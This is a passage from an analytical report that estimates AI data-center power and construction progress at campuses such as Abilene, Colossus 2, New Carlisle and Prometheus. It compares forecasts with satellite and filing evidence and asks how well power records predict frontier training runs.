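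Gas records help check plans for on-site generation. An interstate pipeline needs federal approval, while a developer can build a line within Texas under the state's Railroad Commission, as Crusoe applied to do for Abilene. These filings show when fuel could arrive and sometimes how much. At Nexus Hubbard, the pending air permit covers 5,230 MW of generation, but the contracted gas could run only about 750 MW, which is the better estimate until the developer signs for more gas.

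### How much the load queues miss

The 2 GW of running generators is a rough upper limit on the load missing in mid-2026. The true figure is lower because Colossus 1 now has a grid connection and some of the generators are spares. With 40% extra capacity, as in the turbine example, 2 GW of generators would serve about 1.4 GW of load.

Cleanview expects about 3 GW of on-site generation by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW by the end of 2027, depending on delays. SemiAnalysis also expects 3 GW by the end of 2026, but it measures IT power. Supplying that much IT power would require roughly 4 GW of generation, not counting any spare units, so Cleanview's count may be somewhat low.

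With the same allowance for spares, 5–13 GW of generation would serve 3.6–9.3 GW of load. Some of that load may also appear in load queues because the campuses plan to connect to the grid later. If half of it does, the queues would omit about 2–5 GW at the end of 2027. If none does, they would omit 4–9 GW. The share that has filed requests is a guess, so 2–9 GW is a reasonable range.

That is about 1% of the more than 700 GW that Reuters counted in US connection requests, far too little to offset the duplicates and speculative projects. But it is 4–18% of the 50 GW of growth that the Department of Energy expected from US data centers by 2030. The missing load is also concentrated at a few very large AI campuses, including those of xAI and OpenAI, so omitting one could distort estimates of frontier computing much more than estimates of national electricity demand.

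## Announced campuses compared with what has been built

A campus with its own power plant can stay out of the load queue, but it still needs cleared land, a roof and cooling equipment. Outsiders can therefore check whether a company is building what it announced, and roughly when the computers start. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when each of five US campuses would pass 1 GW of facility power. By its estimates, three had done so by the end of November 2026, two to four months later than forecast.

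### How to tell whether a campus is running

Although data centers look much like warehouses from above, Epoch AI tells them apart by three features: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Free satellite images show when crews clear land and put up buildings, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels of 30 cm or less.

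A finished roof helps predict when a building will open. Epoch AI assumes that the building starts running 150 days after the roof is finished, unless it still lacks cooling or power equipment by then.

Permits can reveal plans before construction starts. Data centers normally need an air permit that lists the number and size of their diesel backup generators. The generators' total capacity is often close to the campus's peak load, but the largest AI campuses increasingly install less backup than that. Building filings give completion dates, though a completed building may still be empty. For the Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, Epoch AI adds six months to the date in the state filing to allow for installing and testing equipment.

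Satellite images can make a campus look further along than it is. In April 2026 Epoch AI counted four buildings at Abilene as running. Oracle then posted that 200 MW was operational there, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI moved its opening date for the other two to late May, according to its *Changelog*.

Companies exaggerate too. In January 2026, xAI founder Elon Musk said that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling. Statements to investors are more trustworthy than social media posts because a company can be sued for giving investors false information. SpaceX gave chip counts and megawatts for Colossus 2 in a securities filing, and Epoch AI found them consistent with the cooling equipment.

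Amazon's standard data-center design has no obvious cooling equipment outside, so Epoch AI can't use its fan-counting method at New Carlisle. It could instead check its count against an October 2025 interview, in which the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana. That figure matched the seven buildings Epoch AI already counted as operational.

Heat is the most direct evidence that computers are running. Meta houses many of the computers at its Prometheus campus in weatherproof tents, which are quick to put up. One group of six tents looked almost complete in May 2026. On August 31, an infrared drone video showed hot roof vents on only four of them, or 67%, which is close to the roughly 69% of capacity at which the gas plant next door was running.

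### Scoring the 1 GW forecast

Epoch AI's November 4, 2025 forecast gives facility power, but its current pages give IT power. The table converts the IT figures to facility power using Epoch AI's default PUEs of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for others. Fayetteville and Prometheus have ranges because hyperscalers share those campuses with outside developers. For Abilene, the table uses Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW per building. The power figures are for the date a campus passed 1 GW or, if it hasn't, the end of November 2026.

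| Campus | Forecast for 1 GW | Passed 1 GW | IT power | Facility power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 23 | 910 MW | 1.09 GW | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February | June 15 | 946 MW | 1.32 GW | 4 months |
| Fayetteville | March (borderline) | Not on current plans | 636 MW | 0.76–0.89 GW | No date |
| Prometheus | May | Not yet, projected for January–July 2027 | 676 MW | 0.81–0.95 GW | 8–14 months |
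| Abilene | July | About November 1 | 824 MW | 1.18 GW | 4 months |

According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, five more buildings began running in March and took the New Carlisle campus past 1 GW. This finding is fairly secure, since Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* also arrived at March through its own satellite analysis. Epoch AI's exact day is a guess based on how long earlier buildings had taken.

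Colossus 2 had 490 MW of IT power on April 6 and 946 MW on June 15, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, so it probably passed 1 GW of facility power between those dates. The forecast of its size was more accurate than the forecast of the date. Epoch AI expected it to have the computing power of 1.4 million H100s in 2026 and now puts it at 1.475 million. The same update raised its IT power from the 946 MW in the early November ranking to 1,246 MW, making it the largest AI data center, ahead of New Carlisle at 1,037 MW.

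Abilene's date is the least certain of the three. In September Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, which together have about 0.88 GW of facility power. It gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts their opening in early November, because the last building looked in March much as Building 3 did about seven months before it opened. If those two are late, Abilene has not yet reached 1 GW.

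The Fayetteville campus, which Microsoft calls Fairwater Atlanta, missed for a different reason. It is finished, but it is smaller than Epoch AI expected. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists all four of its buildings as running since June 14 and projects no further growth. The gap may be only a measurement error. If the true IT power were 1.4 times higher, which is within Epoch AI's usual margin, the campus would have about 1.07 GW of facility power even at the lower PUE. Two more buildings are going up there, but it isn't clear whether Microsoft will use them.

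Prometheus missed its projection by the most, although part of the gap comes from a change in what Epoch AI counts. In April 2026 an industry expert told Epoch AI that five older data centers and one tent on the campus were not part of the AI project, so it removed them. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) had reported Epoch AI's earlier projection that the campus would grow from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. If the older buildings account for the 319 MW, adding them back would bring the campus to 1,130–1,270 MW at the end of November and make it about six months late instead of 8–14.

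Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* also corrects the campus's computing capacity in May 2026 from 760,000 H100-equivalents to 419,000, apparently because the tents were still waiting for power. The correction matters little for the long-term trend, since New Carlisle already had 686,000 and Colossus 2 passed 1.1 million in June.

If all five campuses had met the forecast, they would have had at least 5 GW of facility power by the end of July. They had 4.2–4.4 GW, or 84–88% of that. By the end of November they had at least 5.3 GW, because the campuses that grew beyond 1 GW made up for the two that fell short.

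This is much better than the Texas back-test, in which data centers reached only half their requested size. A better result was to be expected, because Epoch AI picked campuses already under construction and looked only two to eight months ahead. Even over that short period, its forecasts were too optimistic every time. New Carlisle was due in about two and a half months and took four and a half, while Abilene was due in about eight and a half and took twelve. The results are good evidence about the last stage of construction, but they can't show how many connection requests get that far.

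Forecasts for 2027 and later have also slipped. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to be fully operational by September 2027. Epoch AI now expects full operation in the second quarter of 2028, seven to nine months later.

### Stargate: 10 GW promised, about 1.2 GW running

Stargate is a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank to build 10 GW of data centers for OpenAI. By September 2025 the partners had committed to about 7 GW, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank Unveil 5 New Stargate AI Data Center Sites*. In April 2026 Epoch AI counted over 9 GW planned at seven US sites.

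Some of that increase may come from a change of units, because Epoch AI converted every site to facility power. The conversion adds 0.6 GW at Shackelford County.

Much less is running. Epoch AI's April 17 count was 0.6 GW, all at Abilene, and its April 23 update lowered that to 0.3 GW after Oracle's post about the 200 MW. The current figure is about 0.9 GW counting only the buildings Oracle has confirmed, or 1.2 GW with the last two. That is between 9% and 13% of the planned capacity, nearly two years after President Trump announced Stargate.

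That share will probably stay low through 2027, because the other large sites are due to finish in late 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* showed no IT power online at the Milam County, Texas, campus in July 2026. Regulatory filings had indicated that the first building there would be ready by October. In Shackelford County, Vantage planned to hand over the first building in late 2026, after which the tenant has to install the computers.

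The late-2028 date is plausible at the pace of Abilene, which took about 29 months from the first land clearing to the estimated opening of the last building. Construction of the other sites began between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. At 29 months each, they would finish between about December 2027 and August 2028, which leaves some room for delay. However, two of them are nearly twice the size of Abilene, and building so many at once could make workers and equipment harder to find.

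The riskiest announced campus is probably Project Jupiter in New Mexico, where permits and a gas pipeline have already had problems. In September, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projected that the campus would reach full size in the fourth quarter of 2028. That month Oracle, the main tenant, sent the developer a notice of force majeure, which excuses a company from an obligation because of events outside its control. Wheatley (2026) explained in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* that the notice would let Oracle delay payments if the campus misses its 2028 date. Oracle says the project is on schedule and that it remains committed. The notice is therefore good evidence that Oracle considers a delay possible, though it only weakly suggests that Oracle wants to leave.

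### The Abilene expansion

OpenAI had planned to expand the Abilene site from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW. It dropped the expansion in March 2026 and decided to put that capacity at other locations. Microsoft then made a deal with Crusoe, the developer, for the adjacent 900 MW site. Epoch AI expects the Microsoft site to open in two stages, in September and November 2027.

Hardly anything changed for a utility, because the same developer still planned to use about 900 MW in the same place. But the change mattered a lot for estimating OpenAI's future training runs, because assigning the full 2.1 GW to OpenAI would have made the estimate 75% too high.

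The national total may rise if OpenAI builds its 900 MW elsewhere and Microsoft builds 900 MW at Abilene. But an analyst who kept OpenAI's Abilene expansion on the list and added Microsoft's would count the same megawatts twice, much like a duplicate connection request.

### The wider pipeline

The campuses above are among the best-funded in the country, so they are a poor guide to ordinary projects. Across the whole US pipeline, only half of the capacity due to open in 2026 was under construction, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies that The Register published in June and the Russian technology site ServerNews summarized in *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД* (2026). A month later, Patrizio (2026) reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that up to half of that year's capacity could be delayed. The JP Morgan analysis cited by RMI found in May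 that even less of the capacity planned for 2027 was under construction.

Goldman Sachs predicts that only 50–60% of planned capacity will come online, according to Martucci (2026) in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* reports a lower estimate of 35%, based on thousands of planned facilities.

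| Starting point | Result |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's five campuses, already being built | 84–88% of the forecast power running by the end of July 2026 |
| US capacity due in 2026 (Jefferies) | About 50% under construction by June 2026 |
| US capacity due in 2027 (JP Morgan) | Under 40% under construction by May 2026 |
| Planned capacity (Goldman Sachs) | 50–60% expected to come online |
| All announced US capacity (EconoTimes) | About 35% expected to be built |

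These percentages measure different things, but the pattern makes sense. A campus that already has walls and chillers is much more likely to open than one that has only been announced, which may have no power source or permits.

The first two Abilene buildings took 12 months from the start of vertical construction to operation, faster than any other project Cleanview had measured. A project that had not broken ground by June 2026 would have needed to finish in about six months to open that year. Based on the Jefferies figure, roughly half of the capacity due in 2026 was therefore almost certain to be late. The Texas audit then delayed other projects that were almost ready.

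The projects in the JP Morgan figure have more time to catch up. A project that starts by December 2026 could still open by the end of 2027 if it is built as fast as those first Abilene buildings, but most will take longer. Among the campuses that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, which actually took more than 15 months.

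Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* put active data center construction in the state at $89.5 billion in August 2026. If that total includes computing hardware, at about $30 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for about 3 GW. If it covers only the buildings and their equipment, at roughly $10 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for about 9 GW. Even the higher figure is under 2% of the state's 474 GW load queue, though many of the queued projects are not due to start construction yet.

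Despite the delays, forecasts for the next few years remain very high. Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026) reported in November that Goldman Sachs thought another 52 GW of US data center capacity could come online in 2028. The 99 AI data centers in Epoch AI's database, including some outside the United States, together have 20.4 GW of facility power. Epoch AI estimates that they hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. If their share of power is the same, the world total is about 44 GW.

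The Goldman Sachs figure of 52 GW would mean adding more data center capacity in one country in one year than the whole world now uses for AI. The comparison is rough, because the 52 GW includes data centers for other purposes and Epoch AI's coverage could be from 30% to 79%. Still, 52 GW looks more like the sum of companies' schedules than a likely outcome. If 50–60% of it arrived on time, the capacity added that year would be 26–31 GW.

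### Why projects are late

Power contracts are still good evidence that AI companies want more computing if campuses are late because builders can't get turbines, but they are misleading if the companies no longer want it. For most of the five campuses in the forecast, the images show what was missing. Several buildings at New Carlisle still had unfinished generators in February, Colossus 2 lacked cooling in January, and the gas plants for the Prometheus tents weren't ready. At Abilene, the third and fourth buildings looked complete in March but took about two more months to start, and the reason is harder to see from outside. None of these four campuses appears to have been late because its owner had no use for the computers.

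Equipment shortages affect much of the industry. Cleanview reports that the wait for combined-cycle gas turbines, the efficient kind that utilities prefer, grew to as long as seven years. Crusoe bought turbines based on jet engines instead, but other developers also turned to them, and the wait for those grew too. Grid connections can now take seven years, whereas they used to take two in Northern Virginia.

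Cleanview argues that OpenAI's partners lost time by building their own power plants, because New Carlisle reached 1 GW first using the grid. Colossus 2 makes this less clear, since it reached 1 GW faster with its own gas turbines. Counting from the first land clearing, it took less than 16 months, compared with about 25 for New Carlisle and 29 for Abilene. But on-site power can also fail. Cleanview cites reporting by The Information that power and cooling problems took the Abilene campus offline for days at a time during its first winter.

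Martucci also cites local opposition and shortages of skilled labor, which threaten even projects backed by large technology companies. Lordstown, Ohio, which has a small Stargate site, has banned future data centers, and residents of Saline Township, Michigan, are fighting another. Opposition can stop a campus without reducing the company's need for computing, so the company may well request the same power somewhere else.

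Even ordinary delays make power contracts less useful for predicting dates. The record for a single site's power is doubling every ten months, so a four-month delay at every large campus would make the largest one at any given time about 24% smaller than forecast.

### Would falling demand look different?

Falling demand would probably leave some campuses without a tenant and lead companies to cut spending, but there was little sign of either in 2026. Microsoft took over the Abilene expansion soon after OpenAI dropped it. Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capital projects in its latest reported quarter, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Vincent (2026), writing in *Reports* in August, summarized research from Synergy Research, JLL and the Uptime Institute, which found that construction, investment and demand for AI were all still accelerating. JLL is a real estate company that benefits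 from a busy market, so the Microsoft deal and Oracle's spending are better evidence.

These signs may be slow to change, however, because a company that has already ordered chips and signed construction contracts may keep spending for a year or more after its expectations fall. OpenAI's decision at Abilene could also have been partly a reduction, even though it plans to build elsewhere. The best test will be whether the other Stargate sites grow by about 900 MW.

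Financial trouble is the hardest cause to classify. Oracle's free cash flow was negative $5 billion in the quarter, meaning it spent more than its business brought in. An analyst at KeyBanc said Oracle had the weakest cash position of the major hyperscalers. A satellite image of a half-built campus wouldn't show why money had run short. If Oracle runs short while OpenAI is still waiting for computers, demand hasn't changed. But if lenders refuse to finance Oracle because they doubt OpenAI can pay for the computers, the delay may be an early sign of falling demand.

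## How much of a company's power goes into training frontier models

A campus that opens on time may still do little frontier training, because AI companies also run experiments and serve users. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 GW of computing capacity. About half of it went to research and training, but probably only about 5% went to the final training runs that produce released models. Other companies disclose less, so their shares are harder to estimate.

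### From contracts to one training run

OpenAI is the easiest company to follow because it is the only frontier AI company that has directly disclosed its capacity in gigawatts over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks these figures are probably for IT power.

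OpenAI has contracted for about 18–19 GW, roughly ten times what was running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI counted over 9 GW at the seven US Stargate sites in April 2026, and OpenAI leased another 10 GW campus in August, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). Up to 1.5 GW could be in both figures, because SoftBank also owns two of the Stargate sites. Plans can change quickly. OpenAI's planned spending on computing rose from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

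AI uses roughly half of all data-center power, though its share could easily be a third or two-thirds. The previous section's rough estimate of 44 GW of AI capacity worldwide would mean an average draw of 26–35 GW, while all data centers drew an average of about 55 GW in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic use nearly all their capacity for AI, but only part of Google's AI capacity goes to its frontier lab, Google DeepMind.

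| End of 2025, IT power | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| AI capacity running | 1.9 GW | About 3.5 GW |
| Used by the frontier lab | 1.9 GW | About 1.6 GW |
| Research and training | About 0.95 GW | About 1 GW |
| Final training runs, averaged over a year | About 0.09 GW | About 0.1 GW, if OpenAI's share applies |

Google's figures come from estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), converted to power at 977 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Google had almost twice as much AI capacity as OpenAI but probably used about the same amount for frontier research. Its research figure is especially uncertain because Epoch AI inferred it partly from an Alphabet expense category that is mostly AI research and came to $16.8 billion in 2025. SemiAnalysis gives a higher estimate, with DeepMind's training taking about 40% of Google's computing, which would be 1.4 GW.

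The last row averages final training over a whole year, but a run uses many chips for a few months. If OpenAI did all of its final training in a single 100-day run, that run would need about 330 MW of IT power, or 17% of the company's capacity. Cooling would raise the total to 400–470 MW, slightly above the 200–400 MW estimated earlier for GPT-6 Astra.

### Frontier companies' share of the world's AI computing

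The five largest frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In September 2026 Epoch AI published more detailed estimates for each developer.

| Company or lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Growth during 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5× |
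| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0× |
| xAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 3.1× |

These add up to about 6.1 million. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but new chips take time to install. If that takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five had 38% of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running and the share rises to 51%. (A longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, because Epoch AI derives them from chip purchases.)

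The Google estimate shows how much guesswork is involved. Epoch AI starts with 3.42 million H100-equivalents in operation. Google has disclosed that about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business, which includes business customers who use DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

*3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million*

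The estimate for Meta depends on a similar guess that its frontier lab gets about half of the company's AI chips. Most of the rest run the systems that select which posts and advertisements people see. A new Meta campus could therefore be used for Instagram recommendations without adding any computing power for frontier training.

The frontier companies' share of the world's AI computing is probably rising. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% and quadruple their computing each year while the world total triples. Their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Growth that fast may not last, since global chip production would increasingly limit the two companies. But if their share rises, a new gigawatt of AI capacity will be more likely to belong to a frontier company than it was in 2025.

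### Research, final runs and serving users

The most detailed breakdown for a frontier company is two years old. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final training runs, according to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. OpenAI's total cloud bill that year was reportedly $6.8 billion, so final training runs took about 7%, other research and development about two-thirds, and serving users about a quarter.

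Newer evidence comes from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure falls to about 12% without its video models. Both companies are much smaller than OpenAI and can copy methods that others have already tested, so they may need fewer experiments.

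These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, since they keep chips busier than experiments do. Spending is the better guide to power, because a company has to supply electricity to its chips whether or not they are working efficiently.

A different Epoch AI estimate, published with the forecast for 2030, divides AI power about equally between training, experiments and serving. That one-third share for training is hard to reconcile with the 7% for OpenAI's final runs. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of training, since the 7% excludes models that OpenAI trained but never released. The OpenAI figure is better supported because it is based on reported spending.

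Serving users took a larger share in 2025. OpenAI spent about $8 billion, roughly half of its $16.3 billion cloud bill, on research and training. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving, so about 60% went to research and training. Neither figure separates out the final training runs. The 5% for OpenAI at the start of this section combines its 2025 research share with its 2024 share for final runs, which may have changed since.

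How Anthropic divided its computing between research and serving customers in 2026 is uncertain. The company had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of the year and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). In 2025 serving cost 60% of revenue. At that rate it would have cost $9.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the entire computing bill, so its cost must have fallen relative to revenue. If serving cost 20–40% of revenue, it accounted for 37–73% of Anthropic's computing spending. Anthropic may still use most of its computing for research, or serving may now use more.

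### Do companies with more power train larger models?

The table compares the five companies. Running capacity is IT power at the end of 2025. OpenAI disclosed its own figure and estimated Anthropic's in an investor memo. The other three figures are conversions from Epoch AI's chip estimates.

| Company | Contracted or planned | Running | Largest known training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18–19 GW of campuses (April and August 2026) | 1.9 GW | GPT-6 Astra, nearly 10²⁷ operations (2026) |
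| Google | 4.8 GW of power contracts, mostly nuclear (October 2026) | About 1.6 GW for DeepMind | None above 5×10²⁶ in Epoch AI's records (2026) |
| Anthropic | Over 30 GW by the end of the decade (September 2026) | About 1.4 GW | Most 2026 models at or below 10²⁶, larger ones possible |
| Meta | Up to 6.6 GW of nuclear agreements, nearly a third of it optional (January 2026) | About 1 GW for its frontier lab | Llama 4 Behemoth, about 0.5–1×10²⁶ (2025) |
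| xAI | 1.9 GW at Colossus 1 and 2 (November 2026) | About 0.7 GW | Grok 4, about 5×10²⁶ (2025) |

The contracted figures can't be ranked because they measure different things. OpenAI's figures cover campuses, while Google's and Meta's cover contracts for electricity that could supply any of their data centers. 22V Research (2026) compiled Anthropic's figure from the company's deals and warned that the timing could be imprecise.

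Anthropic has not yet committed enough money to pay for 30 GW for more than about two years. OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill works out at roughly $13 billion per gigawatt per year, and at that price 30 GW would cost $390 billion a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, while *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts them at $542–567 billion. The totals differ because the filing has several overlapping measures, as Global Data Center Hub explains. Anthropic also secures buildings first and orders most of the chips later, so some of the 30 GW may be space for chips it has not yet paid for.

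Capacity that is already running is easier to compare with training, but only OpenAI, Meta and xAI have a usable figure for both. OpenAI ranks first on both measures. Meta has more running capacity than xAI, but xAI's largest training run was at least five times the size of Meta's. Meta disclosed that Behemoth used 32,000 H100s, and the operation count in the table assumes they ran for 50–100 days at 35% utilization with 16-bit numbers. The two rankings agree on two of the three pairs of companies, and random rankings would agree on at least two pairs half the time.

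A company's largest training run and its total computing also grow at different rates. xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s in 2024. Grok 4 would have needed about 167,000 for 100 days, an eightfold increase, while xAI's total computing roughly tripled during 2025. Meta used 16,000 H100s for Llama 3 in 2024 and 32,000 for Behemoth, so its largest disclosed run doubled while its frontier lab's computing quadrupled. Two runs per company are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the largest run can grow much faster or slower than the total.

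OpenAI's total power grew about 3.1× a year between 2023 and 2025, while the power of the industry's largest training runs has grown 2.2× a year. If both trends continued, the largest run's share of OpenAI's power would halve in two years. But the OpenAI trend is based on three rounded figures, which are consistent with growth of anywhere from 2.2× to 4.3× in 2024.

Spending figures give more recent totals. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. At $13 billion per gigawatt per year, that buys an average of 3.8 GW, in line with outside forecasts of 5–6 GW by the end of the year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which would pay for about 3 GW. These figures suggest that both companies have grown quickly, but they don't show whether their training runs have grown as fast.

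### Campuses change users

xAI built Colossus 1 and used all of it until May 2026, when SpaceX agreed to rent the whole data center to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Renting it gave Anthropic the equivalent of 24% of its computing at the end of 2025 without any new power contract or grid connection request.

The deal runs through May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026), which relays CNBC's account of SpaceX's prospectus. The chips could therefore return to xAI or go to a third company long before 2029. Google began renting another 110,000 of SpaceX's chips in October 2026. Together the two deals cover about 560,000 H100-equivalents, or 40% of the 1.4 million at Colossus 1 and 2 in mid-2026, not counting Anthropic's part of Colossus 2.

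A change in who uses a data center can also distort historical data. Epoch AI's record of the largest data centers now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in every row for that site, including those for 2024 and 2025, when xAI was using it. Adding up each company's past capacity from that record would therefore count Colossus 1 toward Anthropic's total for those years instead of xAI's.

Anthropic's newer leases may make it harder to tell from power records who is using the electricity. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, partners secure the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing. Forlini reported that Anthropic's rent under these leases is $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of another company's power contract, according to Global Data Center Hub, so a contract in a landlord's name may still depend on Anthropic's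 ability to pay.

### Training across several campuses

A company can train one model at several campuses. In the simplest method, each campus trains a full copy of the model on different data, and the campuses then combine their changes to keep the copies identical. If the model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each takes up 2 bytes, a full set of changes is 2 terabytes and takes 1.6 seconds to send over a 10-terabit-per-second link. If each round of training takes 20 seconds, sending the changes adds at most 8% to the training time. Slower links would add much more, unless the campuses combined their changes less often.

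Google's training capacity is the easiest to underestimate from individual sites, because it has already trained Gemini models across campuses. None of the five largest planned AI data centers in Epoch AI's November ranking belongs to Google. But by Epoch AI's June estimates, Google's four campuses in and around Omaha and Lincoln, Nebraska, had a combined 510,000 H100-equivalents, about 65% more than its largest single site, in Pryor, Oklahoma. It isn't clear that Google has trained one model on all four, but having them close together would make that easier.

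Connection requests for such a group would look like several medium-sized projects, so a search for a single multi-gigawatt site could miss them. Adding up all of Google's requests would include many data centers that never train a frontier model.

### Reinforcement learning and serving users

A language model is first trained to predict text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and the company adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Generating these attempts is much like answering users' questions, and it uses chips less efficiently than the first stage does. Denain and Wu assume a chip utilization of 5–20% for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for the first stage.

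Suppose half of a model's training operations are reinforcement learning, which runs at 10% utilization, and the other half run at 25%. Reinforcement learning then takes 71% of the chip time, and the whole run takes 75% more chip time than if every operation ran at 25%. Two runs with the same number of operations can therefore need different amounts of power.

Much of this work can also be split among campuses, because each attempt is largely separate from the others. A company could generate attempts at one campus and update the model at another. Serving users is even easier to divide, since each conversation can go to whichever data center has room. Forlini reported that Anthropic already has software that distributes its work among four families of chips at different cloud providers. As these uses grow, a company's total power can rise without any one campus becoming large enough for a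 bigger training run.

### How well a campus's capacity predicts its largest run

The best argument for using power to track training is that a campus's power limits how many chips it can run, which in turn limits the size of the model it can train. Training across campuses loosens this limit, but using one large site is simpler. Companies have also said that some sites are for frontier training, as Meta did about a cluster of 100,000 H100s that it built in late 2024.

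If the argument is right, the largest runs should take up most of the largest campuses. The table provides a check for the runs above. It assumes each run lasted 100 days at 35% utilization, except for Behemoth, whose chip count Meta disclosed. The lower figures are for 8-bit arithmetic and the higher ones for 16-bit.

| Run | H100-equivalents needed | Largest campus or cluster the company used | Share |
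|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 84,000–167,000 | Colossus 1, 200,000 (February 2025) | 42–84% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 32,000 | Meta's cluster, 100,000 (late 2024) | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167,000–334,000 | Fairwater Atlanta, 370,000 (February 2026) | 45–90% |
| Most 2026 Claude models | At most 17,000–33,000 | New Carlisle, 470,000 (December 2025) | At most 4–7% |

The first and third rows support the argument. The training runs for Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra were large enough to occupy about half or more of the biggest site available, so someone who knew the size of that site could have predicted the size of the run to within a factor of about two. But both shares assume that training took 100 days, and the same training spread over 200 days would need half as many chips.

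Anthropic is probably the only major user of the New Carlisle campus, which provided about 40% of Anthropic's computing at the end of 2025. By late March 2026 the campus had grown to 690,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 100-day training run of 2×10²⁷ operations at 16-bit precision. That is at least 20 times the training compute of most Claude models released that year. Anthropic may have trained a much larger model there without disclosing its size, or it may have used the campus mostly to run experiments and serve users.

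If New Carlisle's work was divided like Anthropic's spending in 2025, about 650 MW of its 1.09 GW went to research and training. Final training runs took 10–23% of research computing at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, which would be 60–150 MW at New Carlisle. The campus's power contract would be 7 to 18 times its average use for final training, although a single run could briefly use much more than that average.

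Fairwater Atlanta is less clear because Epoch AI lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as users. If OpenAI had half the campus in February 2026, a run the size of GPT-6 Astra would have needed 90–180% of OpenAI's share. Above 100%, OpenAI would have had to take over more of the campus, train for longer or use a second site.

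## How early the signals arrive and what else could move them

Power records can give outsiders years of notice before a data-center campus starts operating. But most of the earliest records are also the easiest to create, so they can change for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Ranking the signals

The lead times below are rough ranges from US cases, and the costs are for a 500 MW campus.

| Signal | Usual lead before computing starts | Cost of faking or abandoning it | Who can see it |
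|---|---|---|---|
| Connection request | 2–7 years | About $100,000 for the Texas study fee, plus a land option | Utility and grid operator; the public mostly sees totals |
| Load forecast | 1–6 years | Nothing for the developer | Anyone, but seldom by campus |
| PPA | Up to 8 years before delivery, often with no computing date | About $88 million a year if the market price is $20 per MWh below the contract price | Anyone, once the buyer announces it |
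| Electric service agreement | 1–5 years | $36–48 million a year in minimum bills | Utility and regulator; the public mostly sees totals |
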